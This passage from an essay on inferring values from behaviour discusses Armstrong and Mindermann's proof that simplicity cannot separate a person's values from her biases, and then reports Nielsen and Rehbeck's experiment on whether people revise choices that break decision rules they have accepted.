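| What she values | How she decides |
| --- | --- |
| Lives and certainty | She picks what she values most |
| Only the number of lives | She picks what she values most, except that sure things attract her |
| Nothing | She takes the sure thing out of habit |
| The reverse of lives and certainty | She picks what she values least |

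Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any values, there is some planner, or way of turning values into behaviour, that would produce that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the values and always produces the behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If the donor says that she wants to save lives, her statement is also behaviour, and the perverse person in the last row would say the same thing.

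This is a deeper problem than being able to divide a known utility function into terms in more than one way. Those competing descriptions all rank every life in the same order, whereas the first and last rows here rank everything in opposite orders. Someone who used the wrong row to try to help the donor could do her great harm.

The obvious reply is that the last row is silly, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

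- Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the values. So no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour alone.
- Given a description of the behaviour, a few lines of code turn it into a pair that fits. For example, the person may value nothing and have a planner that just produces the behaviour. Or she may value doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always pick what she values most.
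- These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.

A similar argument covers the perverse person. Given any pair that fits, we can negate the values and make the planner aim for the opposite of what it is given. The two changes cancel out, so the new pair also fits, and it is about as simple as the old one.

A person whose values match her behaviour exactly never makes a mistaken choice. The choice-based account implies something close to this about everyone. The account is simple, but only because it treats every detail of someone's behaviour as something she wants.

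### How far the proof reaches

The proof depends on the words "about as simple". Two pairs count as comparable if their lengths differ by less than some constant, which depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language. The constant could matter a great deal, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a program's probability for each extra binary digit. A ten-digit difference therefore makes one pair 1,024 times as likely as another. The theorem doesn't rule out a difference of this size in favour of the right pair, but it shows that we have no general reason to expect one.

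Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to record, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, as with Allais's gambles. These are good reasons to expect a long description, but they don't prove that a shorter one is impossible. If the conjecture is false, the right pair may be as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still won't single it out.

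A critic could object that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions. By the same reasoning, a few lines of code could turn a description of that history into a degenerate "law" under which everything happens just as it does, whatever the initial conditions. Yet physicists rely on simplicity and seem to do well, so perhaps psychologists can too.

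I don't think the comparison with physics justifies the simplicity rule, though it is a good comparison. A physicist who wants to predict tomorrow's eclipse can use any description that gets the history right. An observer who only wants to predict the donor's behaviour can likewise ignore the difference between her values and her biases. The difference matters when he wants to help her, because two descriptions that predict the same behaviour can imply opposite ways of helping. There may also be nothing in the donor's head that corresponds to a reward function, in which case no pair of values and biases is the right one, however simple.

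The proof is also limited to behaviour. Two people who would act alike in every situation could still have different brains, and a neuroscientist might find that one deliberates about lives while the other acts from habit. That would be evidence about their values, but the neuroscientist would still have to assume which processes in a brain amount to valuing something and which merely interfere.

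People make such assumptions all the time when they judge each other to be weak-willed or confused, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have learned them from observing behaviour alone. One example is the assumption that people want money however a coin lands. We can rely on it in the betting example because hardly anyone would dispute it. An assumption that rational people don't weight chances would also settle the donor's case, but Buchak and her critics disagree about that assumption.

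### Asking people which rules they want to follow

An experimenter can ask people which rules they accept instead of assuming which rules are rational. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person wouldn't stand by the choice once she understood the rule and what she had chosen.

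Subjects first saw six rules for choosing between gambles, with each rule illustrated by coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves. Since these decisions could affect their pay, they had a reason to accept only rules they agreed with. Then they chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to make people break the rules. Whenever a subject had broken a rule she had accepted, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

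The rules included transitivity and independence. Dominance tells people to take a gamble that gives them a better chance of beating any given prize. According to branch independence, if two gambles share a possible result, replacing it in both with some other result shouldn't change which one a person prefers. The other two rules are that removing an option she didn't want shouldn't change her choice, and that she should choose the same way if asked again. All figures in the table are percentages:

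| Rule | Accepted the rule | Broke it after accepting | Conflicts: changed choices | Conflicts: dropped rule | Conflicts: left both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 90 | 85 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Same choice again | 85 | 46 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 43 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Removing an option | 83 | 38 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Independence | 83 | 75 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | 82 | 24 | 55 | 0 | 41 |

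Subjects who accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it than those who hadn't. Across all questions, those who accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Subjects resolved 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted by changing their choices, and 13 per cent by dropping the rule. They left 37 per cent as they were, and the rest fit none of these descriptions.

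Some subjects might have accepted any rule an experimenter showed them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Only about a tenth of subjects accepted these. When those subjects' choices conflicted with an opposite rule, they changed the choices in 20 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 per cent. So subjects weren't just obeying the experimenter, and many of their original choices seem to have been mistakes by their own standards.

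The evidence is weaker for independence, which matters most for attitudes to risk. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the experiment online with 500 people. Three quarters accepted independence and one quarter accepted its opposite. But they changed choices that conflicted with independence 31 per cent of the time, and choices that conflicted with the opposite rule just as often. Online subjects may have paid less attention. Subjects who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop independence, by 36 per cent to 17, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. If breaking independence were plainly an error, we might expect more careful thinkers to correct it more often.

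Allais's pattern breaks branch independence because the pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, subjects' choices conflicted with that rule in 22 cases. Subjects changed their choices in 12 cases, left the conflict unresolved in nine, and never dropped the rule to keep their choices. This counts somewhat against Buchak's claim that people stand by such choices on reflection, but it comes from a single question about small prizes. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky explained the arguments to people in 1974, few revised their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects may have revised theirs more often because they had already accepted the rule themselves.

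Some subjects who left a conflict unresolved may have been tired. Subjects left conflicts unresolved in 31 per cent of their first opportunities to revise for a given rule and 40 per cent of their last, a difference that could be due to chance. When choosing for oneself instead of accepting a rule cost $1, so that people accepted more rules and faced more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 per cent at the first opportunity to 65 per cent at the last. Other subjects may not have understood why their choices broke the rule, especially for the three rules that involve mixing gambles, where conflicts most often went unresolved. Still others may have thought that a good general rule can have exceptions. A tired subject may still be making a mistake, but one who sees an exception is not, so we can't tell from an unresolved conflict which choice to respect.

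Even when someone revises a choice, we need an assumption to conclude that the earlier choice was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that people's final choices express their preferences better, because people have more information by then. This is reasonable for gambles over a few dollars, but it would be less so if the subject revised her choice out of embarrassment, or if a different explanation would have made her change her mind again.

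An experimenter could use the same method with the donor, but not with these six rules, because someone who cares less about each further life can prefer to save 50 lives for certain without breaking any of them. The experimenter would have to ask about a rule such as "choose whatever saves the most lives on average". Suppose the donor accepts this rule, then sees that it conflicts with her choice of saving 50 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 120. If she switches to the gamble, her first choice probably came from a bias. If she drops the rule, she probably either weights chances or cares less about each further life, and gambles like Allais's could help to show which.
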